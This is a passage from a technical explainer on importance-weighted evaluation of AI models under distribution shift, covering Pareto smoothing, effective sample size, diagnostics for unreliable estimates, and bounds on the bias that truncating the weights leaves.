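3. Replace the M weights, in order, by the values that M draws from the fitted distribution would be expected to have. The j-th largest weight becomes approximately u + (σ/k) × (((j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1).
4. Reduce any new weight that exceeds the largest original weight to that weight.
5. Use the new weights in the normalised estimate, and issue a warning if the estimated k is too high.

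The limit in step 4 matters when the weights level off, because a fitted Pareto curve with a positive k has no upper bound and could otherwise produce weights larger than any that exist.

The earlier example with two exponential distributions shows what the procedure does. The target has rate 1, the source has rate θ, and the weight is exp((θ − 1)x)/θ. The weight exceeds z when x exceeds ln(θz)/(θ − 1). Under the source, the chance of this is

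exp(−θ · ln(θz)/(θ − 1)) = (θz)^(−θ/(θ−1)).

This is a power law with exponent −1/k, so 1/k = θ/(θ − 1) and

k = 1 − 1/θ.

This gives one half at θ = 2, where the variance becomes infinite, and two thirds at θ = 3.

With θ = 3 and 10,000 draws, M is 300. The largest weight is below 200 in about half of samples, but above 1,100 in one in twenty. If the fit recovers the true curve, smoothing sets the three largest weights to 246, 118 and 84 in either case, ignoring the limit in step 4. A ceiling of √n would set the first two to 100. Smoothing therefore removes most of the chance variation in the largest weights without making them all equal.

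*Tail stabilization of importance sampling etimators* (2022), a blog post by Daniel Simpson, who co-wrote the journal article, analyses a simpler method that sets the M largest weights to the threshold. Pareto smoothing does the same and then adds back the expected excess above the threshold, which corrects most of the bias. Another method replaces each of the M weights with their average. Vehtari and colleagues expect this to have a higher variance, because one huge weight can still raise the average considerably.

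The method doesn't suit the running example, where the weights take only three values. The 94 largest weights in a sample of 1,000 are typically ten of 30 and 84 of 2.22, and no smooth curve describes that pattern. Smoothing would also give different weights to ten legal prompts that should count equally. It suits weights that vary continuously, such as the probability ratios of long responses.

### Comparison with plain and truncated weights

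Vehtari and colleagues compared the three methods on the exponential example, with θ from 1.3 to 10 and sample sizes from 100 to 100,000 draws, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. Pareto smoothing always had a lower root mean squared error than plain weighting. It also had a lower error than truncation at √n times the average weight, except at θ = 2 with intermediate sample sizes, where truncation was slightly better. The exception makes sense because the ideal ceiling grows as n^k, which is √n at θ = 2, where k is one half.

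At θ = 3, smoothing had less bias than truncation but slightly more variance. The total errors of the two methods are often similar. In simulations with exact power laws, they needed about the same number of draws for a given accuracy until k reached about 0.65. The methods differ more in their reported standard errors, which leave out bias. With a ceiling of √n, the standard errors become too small once k exceeds one half, whereas with Pareto smoothing they remain useful up to about 0.7.

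Smoothing had the lowest error in all five tests with 16 or 32 dimensions. Truncation sometimes failed in these tests because its ceiling was a multiple of the average weight, so a single enormous weight could raise the ceiling above other large weights, leaving them untruncated. The Pareto fit is less sensitive to a single extreme value.

### The warning threshold

With Pareto smoothing, the typical error is of order n^(k−1) when k is well above one half. To reduce this to 10%, the evaluator needs n^(k−1) = 1/10, which gives the rule of thumb

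n = 10^(1/(1−k)).

Solving for k instead gives the highest tail shape that a sample of n examples can handle, 1 − 1/log₁₀ n. This is 0.5 for 100 examples and 0.67 for 1,000. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning whenever the estimated k exceeds

min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

They chose 10% partly because it matched their experiments, so the rule gives only an order of magnitude. From about 2,200 examples upward, the limit stays at 0.7. The formula alone would allow 0.8 for 100,000 examples. The estimate might well be accurate enough at that limit, but its standard error would be unreliable because most of the error would be bias.

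A rough calculation shows why this happens near 0.7. The largest smoothed weight is of order n^k, so smoothing has a similar effect to a ceiling of n^k. Suppose that the chance of a weight above z is exactly z^(−1/k), for z of 1 or more. In large samples, the bias and the standard error of the truncated average are then

bias ≈ −(k/(1 − k)) × n^(k−1)

standard error ≈ √(2k/(2k − 1)) × n^(k−1).

As the sample grows, the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate, so their ratio depends only on k. They are equal at k = 2/3, and above that the bias is larger. More data reduces the total error, but the bias stays just as large relative to the standard error, so the usual confidence interval remains misleading.

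The rate also determines how much more data it takes to halve the error. Multiplying the sample by m halves the error when m^(k−1) = 1/2, so m = 2^(1/(1−k)). For k = 0.7 this is 2^(3.33), or about ten. (The article gives 4^(1/0.7), which is about 7, but its own convergence rate implies ten.) When the variance is finite, four times the data is enough. With a ceiling of √n and k = 0.7, it takes about 25 times the data.

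| Tail shape k | Sample size by the rule | Bias relative to standard error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 320 | 0.6 | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 2,200 | 1.2 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 2.4 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | 6.0 | 1,000 times |

The evaluator can only estimate k, and the estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. Even an efficient method has a standard error of about (1 + k)/√M. If the true k is 0.6, the standard error is 0.16 for 1,000 examples and 0.09 for 10,000, so an estimate slightly below the threshold is only weak evidence that the true k is below it. For small samples, Vehtari and colleagues pull the estimate towards 0.5, as if ten further observations supported that value. With 100 examples and M = 20, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.77. The threshold at that sample size is also 0.5, so the adjustment can't move an estimate across it.

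The estimated k describes the weights likely to appear in a sample of a given size, which may differ from the true tail. In a test with two heavy-tailed distributions, the estimate was 0.64 with 100 draws but −0.28 with 100,000, because the larger sample showed that the weights levelled off.

This is an advantage when the weights have a maximum but it is too high to be useful in practice. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a heavy-tailed source for a normal target. The weights had a maximum in every case, so the true variance was finite, but in 1,024 dimensions that maximum was about 2 × 10⁷⁷. By 128 dimensions, only a few points had any appreciable weight. The estimated k rose above 0.7 and eventually above 1, which correctly indicated that the importance sampling estimate was useless. True importance weights average one, so their true k is always below 1. An estimated k above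 1 means that the sample is far too small to show this.

If losses vary greatly between mistakes, the products of weight and loss can have a heavier tail than the weights. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend estimating k for both and using the higher value, although they smooth only the weights.

### Testing a model without refitting it

The best-known use of Pareto smoothing is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a statistical model on each data point after fitting it to all the others. With importance weighting, a single fit to all the data can replace the hundreds of fits this might otherwise require. For a Bayesian model, that fit produces a sample of plausible parameter values, which serves as the source. The target is the sample that a fit without one data point would produce. Each set of parameter values gets a weight proportional to one divided by the probability it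 gives to the omitted point.

Vehtari and colleagues tried Pareto smoothing on models that predicted the levels of 105 proteins in 283 breast cancer tumours. For each protein they compared two models, one with normally distributed errors and one that allowed for outliers. Fitting all the models once took about 30 hours. Refitting them without each tumour in turn would have taken 125 days, whereas the smoothing took less than a minute.

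The estimated k exceeded 0.7 in 352 of about 30,000 cases for the normal models and in 53 for the other models. Most of these cases were tumours that strongly influenced the fit. Comparison with exact refits showed that the reported standard errors were accurate only when k was below 0.7. The warning was useful here because the researchers could replace the doubtful estimates with exact ones. Refitting only the flagged cases took 42 hours and corrected large errors in the comparisons between models.

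Leaving out a whole group, such as all the patients of one hospital, is harder. Those patients largely determine the hospital's parameters in the full fit, so the source is far from the target. Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, found that standard Pareto smoothing is often unreliable here. Averaging over the possible values of the hospital's parameters before computing the weights made it much more reliable, because this brings the source closer to the target, which smoothing the weights can't do. They compared several ways of calculating this average. The fastest can be biased, and a more accurate one takes considerably more computing time.

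### Modelling all the weights

Yao and Tikhonov (2026) point out in *Post-stratified importance sampling* that a low estimate of k doesn't provide a confidence interval. Yao also co-wrote the Pareto smoothing article. Yao and Tikhonov's new method models the whole distribution of the weights, along with the average score at each weight.

It uses two facts. Examples with the same weight have the same average score in the source and the target, so the evaluator can estimate that average, m(w), from source data without any weighting. And if q(w) is the density of the weights in the source, their density in the target is w · q(w). The true average is therefore

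μ = ∫ m(w) · w · q(w) dw.

Yao and Tikhonov estimate m(w) with a flexible regression and q(w) with a curve that has a Pareto tail, then calculate the integral numerically. If the evaluator smooths neither, the result is the plain weighted average. The evaluator can repeat the calculation for many plausible versions of both curves and form an interval from the resulting estimates.

In the running example, each weight corresponds to one kind of prompt, so the method amounts to estimating the error rate for each kind and multiplying it by the office's share. If the shares are known, model A's variance falls to 2.2/n, the part that normalising can't reduce.

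On benchmark problems with 50 dimensions, the method generally had a lower error than the normalised estimate or Pareto smoothing. The intervals depend on the fitted curves being accurate, including in the tail, where there are few examples. In one version that Yao and Tikhonov analyse, the integral stops at the largest weight in the sample, so it omits any part of the target where the weights are larger.

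## Detecting an unreliable estimate

About 13% of samples of 200 benchmark prompts contain no legal prompts. In those samples, the normalised estimate of model A's error rate is typically about 4.3%, with an apparent standard error of 2.2 points, although the true rate is 15%. Truncating or smoothing the weights doesn't help, because the sample has no very large weights to correct. The evaluator can discover the problem only by checking the weights or by comparing the sample with something known about the target.

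### Deriving the effective sample size

Most evaluators first compute the effective sample size. Owen gives a short derivation, which treats the weights as fixed numbers and assumes that every loss has the same variance σ². The variance of the normalised estimate is then

σ² × Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)².

A plain average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In large samples, m/n approaches one divided by the mean squared weight. In the running example this is 1/9.72, or about 10.3%, so 1,000 benchmark prompts count as about 103.

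Owen cautions that the weights are not really fixed, because both the weight and the loss depend on the input. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) therefore includes the loss in its definition of effective sample size, which is the number of labelled examples from the target that would give the same variance as the normalised estimate. Deriving the usual formula from this definition requires three approximations.

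1. In large samples, the variance of the normalised estimate is about E_s[w²(ℓ − μ)²]/n. By the weighting identity, this equals E_t[w(ℓ − μ)²]/n.
2. Replace the average of the product, E_t[w(ℓ − μ)²], with the product of the averages, E_t[w] × Var_t(ℓ). The variance of the loss then cancels, which leaves n/E_t[w], or n/E_s[w²].
3. Estimate the mean weight and the mean squared weight from the sample.

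The second step ignores any relation between an example's weight and how far its loss is from the average. Kong, Liu and Wong, who helped to popularise the formula in 1994, acknowledged that the omitted term isn't guaranteed to be small, but they liked the result because it doesn't involve the loss. Huang and colleagues, who use the formula when training language models, state the condition that the weights be only weakly correlated with the quantities being averaged.

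The condition fails for model A, because the product of the averages is 9.72 × 0.1275, or 1.24, but the average of the product is 2.77. A thousand benchmark prompts are therefore worth 46 labelled office prompts, less than half the number the formula gives.

### Including the loss

The evaluator can avoid the second approximation by estimating both variances from the weighted losses. With e for the normalised estimate, the loss-specific effective sample size is

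Σ wᵢ × Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − e)² / Σ wᵢ²(ℓᵢ − e)².

The table gives its large-sample value for 1,000 benchmark prompts and the three models from earlier sections.

| | Usual formula | Loss-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (fails most on legal prompts) | 103 | 46 |
| Model B (fails more evenly) | 103 | 64 |
| Model C (never fails on legal prompts) | 103 | 409 |

Vehtari and colleagues give a similar formula but put the unweighted variance of the losses in the numerator. For model A, their formula gives 11, because errors are much rarer on the benchmark than in the office. The weighted variance is closer to the definition.

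Elvira and colleagues suggest another version, which replaces each weight in the usual formula with the product of the weight and the absolute loss. For an error rate, this counts only the errors. In a sample of 1,000 prompts with the expected composition, the 31 errors are equivalent to about 6 equally weighted ones. The relative standard error of the plain estimate is roughly one over the square root of that number, or 40%, which is 6 percentage points on an error rate of 15%. If the developer counts correct answers instead, the equivalent number is 119, so this version describes the precision of one particular score.

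The usual formula for effective sample size ignores the loss, so it can be too high or too low. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution from a source shifted by up to three standard deviations, the formula was always too high. In large samples, a shift of m standard deviations makes it too high by a factor of 1 + m², which is 5 at m = 2. When the source's standard deviation is twice the target's, the formula gives 66% of n, but the true figure is 116%, so the estimate is more precise than one from n target examples. A low effective sample size therefore doesn't prove that the estimate is poor.

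When the event is rare, the effective sample size can be a poor guide to an estimate's accuracy. Owen's improved simulation of the software project had an effective sample size of 7,470 out of 200,000 draws, or 4%, but its variance was about 1,200 times lower than that of plain sampling. Conversely, if the source and target are identical, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is n, even if the sample is too small to contain a single example of the rare event.

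The usual formula for effective sample size also can only give a value between 1 and n. For responses of 1,000 tokens in the earlier example, the mean squared weight is 21,000, so a thousand logged responses should count as about a twentieth of one response, but the formula gives at least 1. It can't show that the variance is infinite either. In the exponential example with θ = 3, where the variance is infinite, a typical sample of 10,000 draws still has an effective sample size of roughly 800.

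### Using the original weights

Truncation makes the weights more equal, which raises the effective sample size but also biases the estimate. The table shows this for the running example, using expected estimates before normalising.

| Ceiling | Effective sample size | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 15.0% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 17% | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 37% | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 58% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
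| 2.22 | 68% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.556 | 100% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

A ceiling of 0.556 makes all the weights equal. This maximises the effective sample size, but the normalised estimate is then the same as the benchmark score. The effective sample size of truncated weights describes the variance of the truncated estimate. The evaluator needs the original weights to judge how far apart the source and target are. The same applies to tempered or smoothed weights.

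Evaluators who report the effective sample size of modified weights should also report how much the modification changed them. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report both for several ways of choosing sepsis treatments, using 500 patients' records and a cap of 20 on the ratio at each step. A plain language model had an effective sample size of 2.1, and one combined with their selection method had 1.9. But the cap affected 89% of the plain model's ratios and 47% of the combined model's, so the plain model's slightly higher effective sample size doesn't show better overlap. Lee et al. present these figures as context, because their main estimate comes from a fitted model of outcomes rather than from the weights.

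A fixed percentage is a poor threshold for the effective sample size because the precision of the estimate depends on the absolute number. The percentage measures how much of the data the weighting wastes. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites a common recommendation that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the sample. Its own weights gave 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.2%. The running example gives 103 out of 1,000 and just passes, although by the same formula the two estimates are about equally precise.

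### Examples that the sample missed

The sample of 200 prompts with no legal prompts has a high effective sample size because it is unrepresentative. The table compares it with samples that contain one legal prompt and samples that contain the expected two. The other prompts are in their expected proportions, and each estimate is an average over samples with the same number of legal prompts.

| Legal prompts in the sample | None | One | Two |
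|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 13% | 27% | 27% |
| Effective sample size | 69% | 14% | 10% |
| Mean weight | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Largest weight's share of the total | 1.6% | 18% | 15% |
| Normalised estimate | 4.3% | 10.6% | 15.0% |

The effective sample size is highest in the worst sample, which contains no legal prompts. Adding one would reduce it from about 137 examples to 28. The loss-specific version has the same weakness because it also uses only the weights of the sampled examples.

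The evaluator can detect the problem from the mean weight, which has an expectation of one. The mean of 0.71 suggests that the sample lacks examples that make up about 29% of the target (the actual figure is 30%). The standard error estimated from the observed weights is only 0.03, which puts the mean more than eight standard errors below one. Across samples of 200 prompts, the mean weight's standard deviation is 0.21, so 0.71 is fairly ordinary, but the evaluator can't learn this from a sample without legal prompts. A mean this far below one with such a small estimated standard error is evidence that large weights are missing.

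The evaluator must check the mean weight before normalising, because normalising sets it to one. This check is impossible if the weights are known only up to a constant factor. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses the mean weight alongside the effective sample size and confidence intervals. In its simulation, all three showed the same estimates to be unreliable. In the sample without legal prompts, only the mean weight shows that the estimate is unreliable.

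The mean weight can also reveal errors in the recorded source probabilities. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which deals with advertising logs, notes that the expected weight is one for any new system if the old system's probabilities are correct. If each recorded probability were half its true value, the mean weight would be about two. The check requires the complete log, which was unavailable in that study because the published data were a subsample.

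A mean weight near one doesn't show that the target probabilities are right. The mistaken office shares in the first section still give weights that average one, because any set of target shares that adds up to 100% does.

The mean weight would approach one as the sample grew if legal prompts were only rare in the benchmark, but it would stay near 0.70 however many prompts the developer labelled if the benchmark could never produce them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that logs alone cannot determine the contribution of situations and actions that the source never produces. To estimate that contribution, the evaluator needs new data or further assumptions.

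### Why the estimated variance can be misleading

Another common check is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the sample and stop collecting data once it is small enough. For the plain estimate, here written e, the formula is

(1/n²) × Σ wᵢ²ℓᵢ² − e²/n.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a small estimated variance can't be a reliable test of whether the sample is large enough. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This sample size depends only on ε, provided the mean square of the loss under the target is at most 1. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large, so for some problems the test will probably be satisfied long before the estimate is accurate.

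For ε = 0.1, their upper limit on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³, so the theorem has no direct practical use. However, the failure also occurs in small samples. Their coin example from earlier shows this with a loss that is always 1, so the right answer is 1. The target averages 70 heads in 100 flips, but 100 sets of flips from the fair coin typically include none with more than about 62 heads. The estimate is then roughly 0.05, with an apparent standard error of about 0.03. It is wrong by about 0.95 because the sample lacks the results that make up most of the target, and their absence also makes the variance look small.

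A small estimated variance is therefore necessary for a reliable estimate but not sufficient. Chatterjee and Diaconis suspected that normalised versions, including the effective sample size, have the same problem, but they didn't prove it. They also expected it to affect estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. Building on their work, Sanz-Alonso later suggested replacing the effective sample size with n/exp(D), estimated from the normalised weights, when the variance may be infinite. This estimate is 41% of n in the running example and rises to 86% in the sample without legal prompts.

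The usual confidence interval can be unreliable even when the sample includes some large weights, because it assumes that the estimate is approximately normally distributed. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* warns that this assumption is doubtful when the largest weights are big relative to the number of examples.

### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a diagnostic that is not itself a weighted estimate of anything:

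largest weight / sum of the weights.

The evaluator calculates this for many independent samples of the same size and averages the results. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, the sample size is probably sufficient. The scale of the weights cancels, so the evaluator only needs to know them up to a constant factor.

Where Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size theorem applies, a sample much smaller than exp(D) misses most of the target, and its few largest weights make up much of the total. In a large enough sample, many examples have weights of similar size and no single one contributes much to the total. Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that the largest weight's average share of the total must be small whenever the mean weight is reliably close to one, although their numerical bound is too loose to use.

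They tried the method on counting paths across a 10 × 10 grid, a problem Orenstein also used. The average share was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws, small at around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000. In the coin example, the method correctly showed that small samples were insufficient, while the estimated standard deviation was unstable and often misleading.

In a single sample, the share is closely related to the effective sample size. If the share is Q, the effective sample size lies between 1/Q and 1/Q². In Owen's first simulation of the software project, one draw had 43% of the weight, which limits the effective sample size to at most 5.4, and the actual value was 4.9. For the sepsis policy with an effective sample size of 1.9, one patient had 67% of the weight. Reporting the share is still useful because it identifies an example that the evaluator can inspect. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends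 showing it next to the 99.5th percentile of the weights.

Averaging the share over independent samples is important. The share is only 1.6% in the sample of 200 prompts that has no legal prompts, but averages about 13% across samples of that size. A developer who can draw new samples from a proposal can calculate this average without labelling anything, but an evaluator who inherits one benchmark has only one value. Resampling the same 200 prompts wouldn't help, because they include no legal prompts.

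The method can fail even with averaging, as Chatterjee and Diaconis show with an artificial example. Suppose the source gives equal probability to a million items, but one of them makes up half of the target. Nearly every sample of 1,000 misses that item and contains only the others, which each have a weight of 0.5. The largest share of the total weight is then 0.1%, which appears safe, but the mean weight is 0.5, which correctly indicates that half of the target is missing.

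The tail shape k, described in the previous section, is another diagnostic that doesn't depend on a weighted estimate, but it too relies on the weights in the sample.

### Comparing weighted inputs with the target

If the evaluator knows some feature of the target, such as its proportion of legal prompts, the weighted source sample should reproduce it. The calculation is the normalised estimate with the feature in place of the loss:

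Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where g is the feature. It requires no labels, only descriptions of the source examples and a sample or summary of target inputs. It also works for weights known only up to a constant.

In the sample without legal prompts, the weighted share of legal prompts is zero, compared with 30% in the office. In a sample of 1,000 prompts that includes 15 legal prompts instead of the expected 10, the weighted share is 39%, which helps to explain why model A's estimated error rate is too high. Some difference is normal, since the standard error of the weighted share is about 7 percentage points with 1,000 prompts.

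The most informative features to compare are those the evaluator didn't use to calculate the weights. Suppose that legal prompts average 300 words on the benchmark and 900 in the office. Weights based only on the kind of prompt would give the right share of legal prompts but the wrong average length. The mismatch would cast doubt on the assumption that the office's legal prompts are as difficult as the benchmark's. If the method for estimating the weights forces some features to match, their agreement provides no further evidence.

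A mismatch in a feature doesn't show how much the error rate will change, because that feature may not affect the loss. Even when the recorded features match, unrecorded features may differ, or the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed.

Looking at what the heavily weighted examples have in common also helps. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) argues that inspecting weights individually or in aggregate is not enough, because evaluators need to know which patterns of cases and decisions receive large weights. Its method groups cases around representative examples so that an expert can judge them. In the running example, this would show that ten legal prompts carry 30% of the weight, and a lawyer could judge whether they resemble the office's work.

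### Labelling a few target examples

Testing whether the loss on a given kind of input is the same in both populations requires labels from the target. Even a small number of labels can reveal a large error. Suppose the developer labels 50 random office prompts after estimating an error rate of 4.3%. Six or more errors would occur only 2% of the time if that estimate were correct, but they occur 78% of the time at the true rate of 15%, so this check would usually expose the problem.

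Detecting a smaller error in the estimate requires many more labels. If model A failed on 60% of the office's legal prompts, its true error rate would be 21%, and the developer would need to label about 300 random office prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from a weighted estimate of 15%. This calculation treats the weighted estimate as exact, although its standard error with 1,000 benchmark prompts is over 5 percentage points.

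Labelling only the heavily weighted kind of prompt is more efficient. If the benchmark failure rate were known exactly, about 50 legal prompts from the office would distinguish a failure rate of 60% from one of 40%. But ten legal prompts from the benchmark give that rate a standard error of 15 points, so the developer would also need more of them. This check could not detect a change in the error rate on chat or programming prompts.

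### Plotting the estimate against the ceiling

Plotting the truncated estimate at many ceilings shows how much the result depends on the largest weights. Raising the ceiling by one unit raises the estimate by

(1/n) × the sum of the losses on examples with weights above the ceiling.

In the running example, this is 0.4 points for model A and 0.2 for model B at any ceiling between 2.22 and 30. Both curves rise until the ceiling reaches the largest weight, so any lower ceiling in that range reduces both estimates. The curves cross at 12, so the choice between the models depends on the ceiling. Orenstein's method, described earlier, automates this kind of comparison.

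A curve that levels off well below the largest weight suggests that truncating where it levels off adds little bias, provided the sample contains enough large weights. Without legal prompts, the curve is completely flat above 2.22. The plot also can't show whether the weights are wrong or the relation between inputs and losses has changed, since every point uses the same weights and source labels.

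*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* instead compared a doubly robust estimate, which combines weights (here capped at 10) with an outcome model, with an estimate from an outcome model alone. The two differed by 0.055, more than the permitted 0.02. They differed by 0.007 when the reward was adjusted for confounding, meaning differences between patients that affected both treatment and outcome. Disagreement shows that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both rely on outcome models and could share an error.

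### An order of use

Several of these checks need no labels, so an evaluator can run them before paying for any. A sensible order is:

1. Calculate the mean of the original weights and compare weighted features with the target. If a group is missing, collect examples of it before relying on any other diagnostic.
2. Calculate the effective sample size, the largest weight's share and, for continuous weights, the tail shape k. Inspect the examples with the largest weights.
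3. Once source labels are available, calculate the loss-specific effective sample size and the standard error, and plot the estimate against the ceiling.
4. Label some target examples, with extra labels for the kinds of input that carry the most weight.

When a proposal is designed to produce a rare event, the loss-specific figures should take priority over the usual effective sample size, which can be very low even when the plain estimate is excellent. The evaluator should also choose the ceiling and the acceptable error before comparing models. In the running example, an evaluator who chose the ceiling afterwards could make either model win.

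## Bounding and reducing the bias left by truncation

With 1,000 benchmark prompts and a ceiling of 10, the truncated estimate of model A's error rate has an expected value of 7% and a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, is an interval for that expected value, not for the true error rate of 15%. It contains 7% in about 91% of samples and the true rate in about 10%.

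More data makes the interval less likely to contain the true rate, because the interval narrows while the bias stays at 8 points. About 36% of intervals contain the true rate with 100 prompts, and almost none do with 10,000. Raising the ceiling as the sample grows may not help, as the exponential example with a ceiling of √n showed. The evaluator can widen the interval to allow for the bias or reduce the bias by predicting the losses that truncation leaves out.

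### The missing-weight bound

The bias formula for truncation, with its sign reversed, gives the amount by which the true average loss exceeds the expected truncated estimate:

gap = Σ [t(x) − min(t(x), τ · s(x))] · L(x).

The brackets are never negative, and they add up to the share of the target that truncation removes, which is one minus the mean truncated weight. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, it follows that

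0 ≤ gap ≤ 1 − mean truncated weight.

In the running example, the mean truncated weight is 0.80, so 20% of the target is missing and model A's error rate must lie between 7% and 27%. It is 7% if the model never fails on the missing part and 27% if it always does. The upper bound also equals one minus the truncated estimate of accuracy, which was 73%. For ratings between −1 and 1, the truncated estimate could be off by as much as 0.20 in either direction.

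The bound holds even when the source lacks part of the target. If the benchmark had no legal prompts, the mean weight would be 0.70 and the weighted error rate 3%, giving a range of 3% to 33%. The bound also helps when a sample misses legal prompts by chance. A typical sample of 200 prompts with no legal ones gives a range of about 3% to 32%, whereas the usual interval around the normalised estimate is about 0% to 9%.

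The bound holds only if the weights are correct. The mistaken office shares in the first section, with 15% legal prompts instead of 30%, would give a range of 7.7% to 12.7%, which excludes the true rate. The bound also assumes that each kind of prompt is equally difficult in both places.

Model B's range is 7.4% to 27.4%, almost the same as model A's. With a ceiling of 10, we therefore cannot tell which model performs better, although model A has the better truncated estimate.

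The bound of 20 points is much tighter here than the bias limit Liang and colleagues use for their ceilings. Their limit is the mean squared weight divided by the ceiling, which is 9.72/10, or 97 points.

### Inner and outer intervals

The range of 7% to 27% uses expected values, so an evaluator with a finite sample must also allow for sampling error. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) do this with two intervals. The outer interval describes the sampling error of the truncated average. The inner interval describes the gap between that average and the target value, and its width is the missing weight plus a margin for error in estimating that weight.

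With 1,000 benchmark prompts, the outer interval is typically 7% ± 4.1 points, and the missing weight is 20% ± 6.4 points. Adding the missing weight and its margin to the upper end gives a final interval of about 3% to 38%. If the outer interval and the bound on the missing weight each hold with 95% confidence, the final interval holds with at least 90% confidence.

The evaluator can get a shorter interval by estimating the upper end directly, as one minus the truncated accuracy. This estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the interval runs from about 3% to 32%, with roughly 95% confidence. The interval is shorter because one more legal error raises the truncated average and lowers the missing weight, and the two changes largely cancel.

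Even so, truncation has no advantage in this case. The usual interval around the plain weighted estimate is typically 15% ± 11.8 points, or about 3% to 27%. The truncated interval is more useful when the weights have no maximum and the plain estimate's standard error is unreliable.

A wide outer interval calls for more data from the same source, while a wide inner interval calls for data from a different source. With 100,000 benchmark prompts and the same ceiling, the outer interval would shrink to ±0.4 points, but the missing weight would still be 20%. To reduce that, the developer would have to collect legal prompts or use the larger sample to justify a higher ceiling.

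Bottou and colleagues drop examples whose weights exceed the ceiling, although they call this clipping. The same argument applies, but the range is wider because dropping an example removes all of its weight. In the running example, the range would be 3% to 33%. They set the ceiling at the fifth-largest weight in the data, but they acknowledge that the theory requires the evaluator to choose it beforehand.

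An experiment on the Bing search engine tested the intervals, using the score threshold that determines which advertisements appear prominently above the results. For five weeks, the experiment multiplied this threshold by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded 22 million result pages. Reweighting these pages predicted what would happen at other thresholds. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower. The inner intervals widened sharply for thresholds outside the range the randomisation covered.

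### Bias and non-normality after trimming

The usual interval also assumes that the estimate is approximately normally distributed. *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Ma and Wang, 2018) studies when this assumption fails. There, economists know the outcomes of people who received a treatment and want to estimate the average outcome if everyone had received it. They weight each treated person by one divided by that person's probability of treatment, and often drop people whose probability is very small.

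If the tail shape k is below one half, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. If k is above one half, the result depends on how the ceiling compares with n^k, the typical size of the largest weight.

| Ceiling | Distribution of the estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Far above n^k | Heavy-tailed and usually skewed | Negligible |
| About n^k | Not normal | Similar to the random error |
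| Far below n^k | Normal | Larger than the random error |

A ceiling of order n^k minimises the mean squared error, as Ionides had found, but it makes the usual confidence interval wrong because the estimate is neither centred on the true value nor normally distributed. With a much lower ceiling, the estimate is normally distributed again but still centred on the wrong value.

Ma and Wang's remedy estimates the bias and replaces the normal approximation:

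1. Take the treated people with the smallest probabilities of treatment, and fit their outcomes with a line or a quadratic curve in that probability.
2. Use the curve to predict the average outcome of everyone below the trimming threshold, and add the missing amount to the estimate.
3. Repeat the calculation on many subsamples, each much smaller than the full data set. Use the spread of the results, in units of their own standard errors, to set the ends of the interval.

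Ordinary bootstrapping, which resamples the full number of examples with replacement, fails when the variance is infinite. The correction requires a ceiling that rises quickly enough with the sample size, which rules out a fixed ceiling, and outcomes that change smoothly with the weight. In the running example, the evaluator can't infer anything about the error rate on legal prompts from chat and programming prompts, so fitting a curve through their error rates wouldn't help.

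Ma and Wang applied the method to a job-training programme of the 1970s, comparing the earnings of 185 participants with those of 1,157 people from a national survey. A randomised experiment had put the benefit at $1,794. Without trimming, the weighted estimate was $1,451, with a corrected interval from −$1,763 to $2,739. This interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the programme had any benefit. It also extends more than twice as far below the estimate as above it, an asymmetry that a normal approximation would have missed. The threshold that minimised the estimated error removed only five people. Across a range of thresholds, the corrected estimates stayed close to the experimental result, whereas the usual intervals were too narrow and moved with the threshold.

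### Truncating only the residual

Ma and Wang's curve is a simple outcome model, meaning a model that predicts the loss of an example from its inputs. An evaluator who has such a model can use it for the whole population instead of only for the dropped examples. Write g(x) for the predicted loss. The doubly robust estimate is

average of g(x) over the target + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(ℓᵢ − g(xᵢ)).

The first part is the model's prediction for the target, which requires target inputs but no target labels. The second part uses the residuals, ℓᵢ − g(xᵢ), on the labelled source examples to correct the model's mistakes. The evaluator should fit the model on separate data, because a model fitted to the same examples will have residuals that are too small.

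Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, brought the method from survey statistics and causal inference to the evaluation of decision systems. They showed that its bias is an average of the model's error multiplied by the error in the weights. In the notation used here, with v(x) for the weight that the evaluator actually applies,

bias = Σ s(x) · (v(x) − w(x)) · (L(x) − g(x)).

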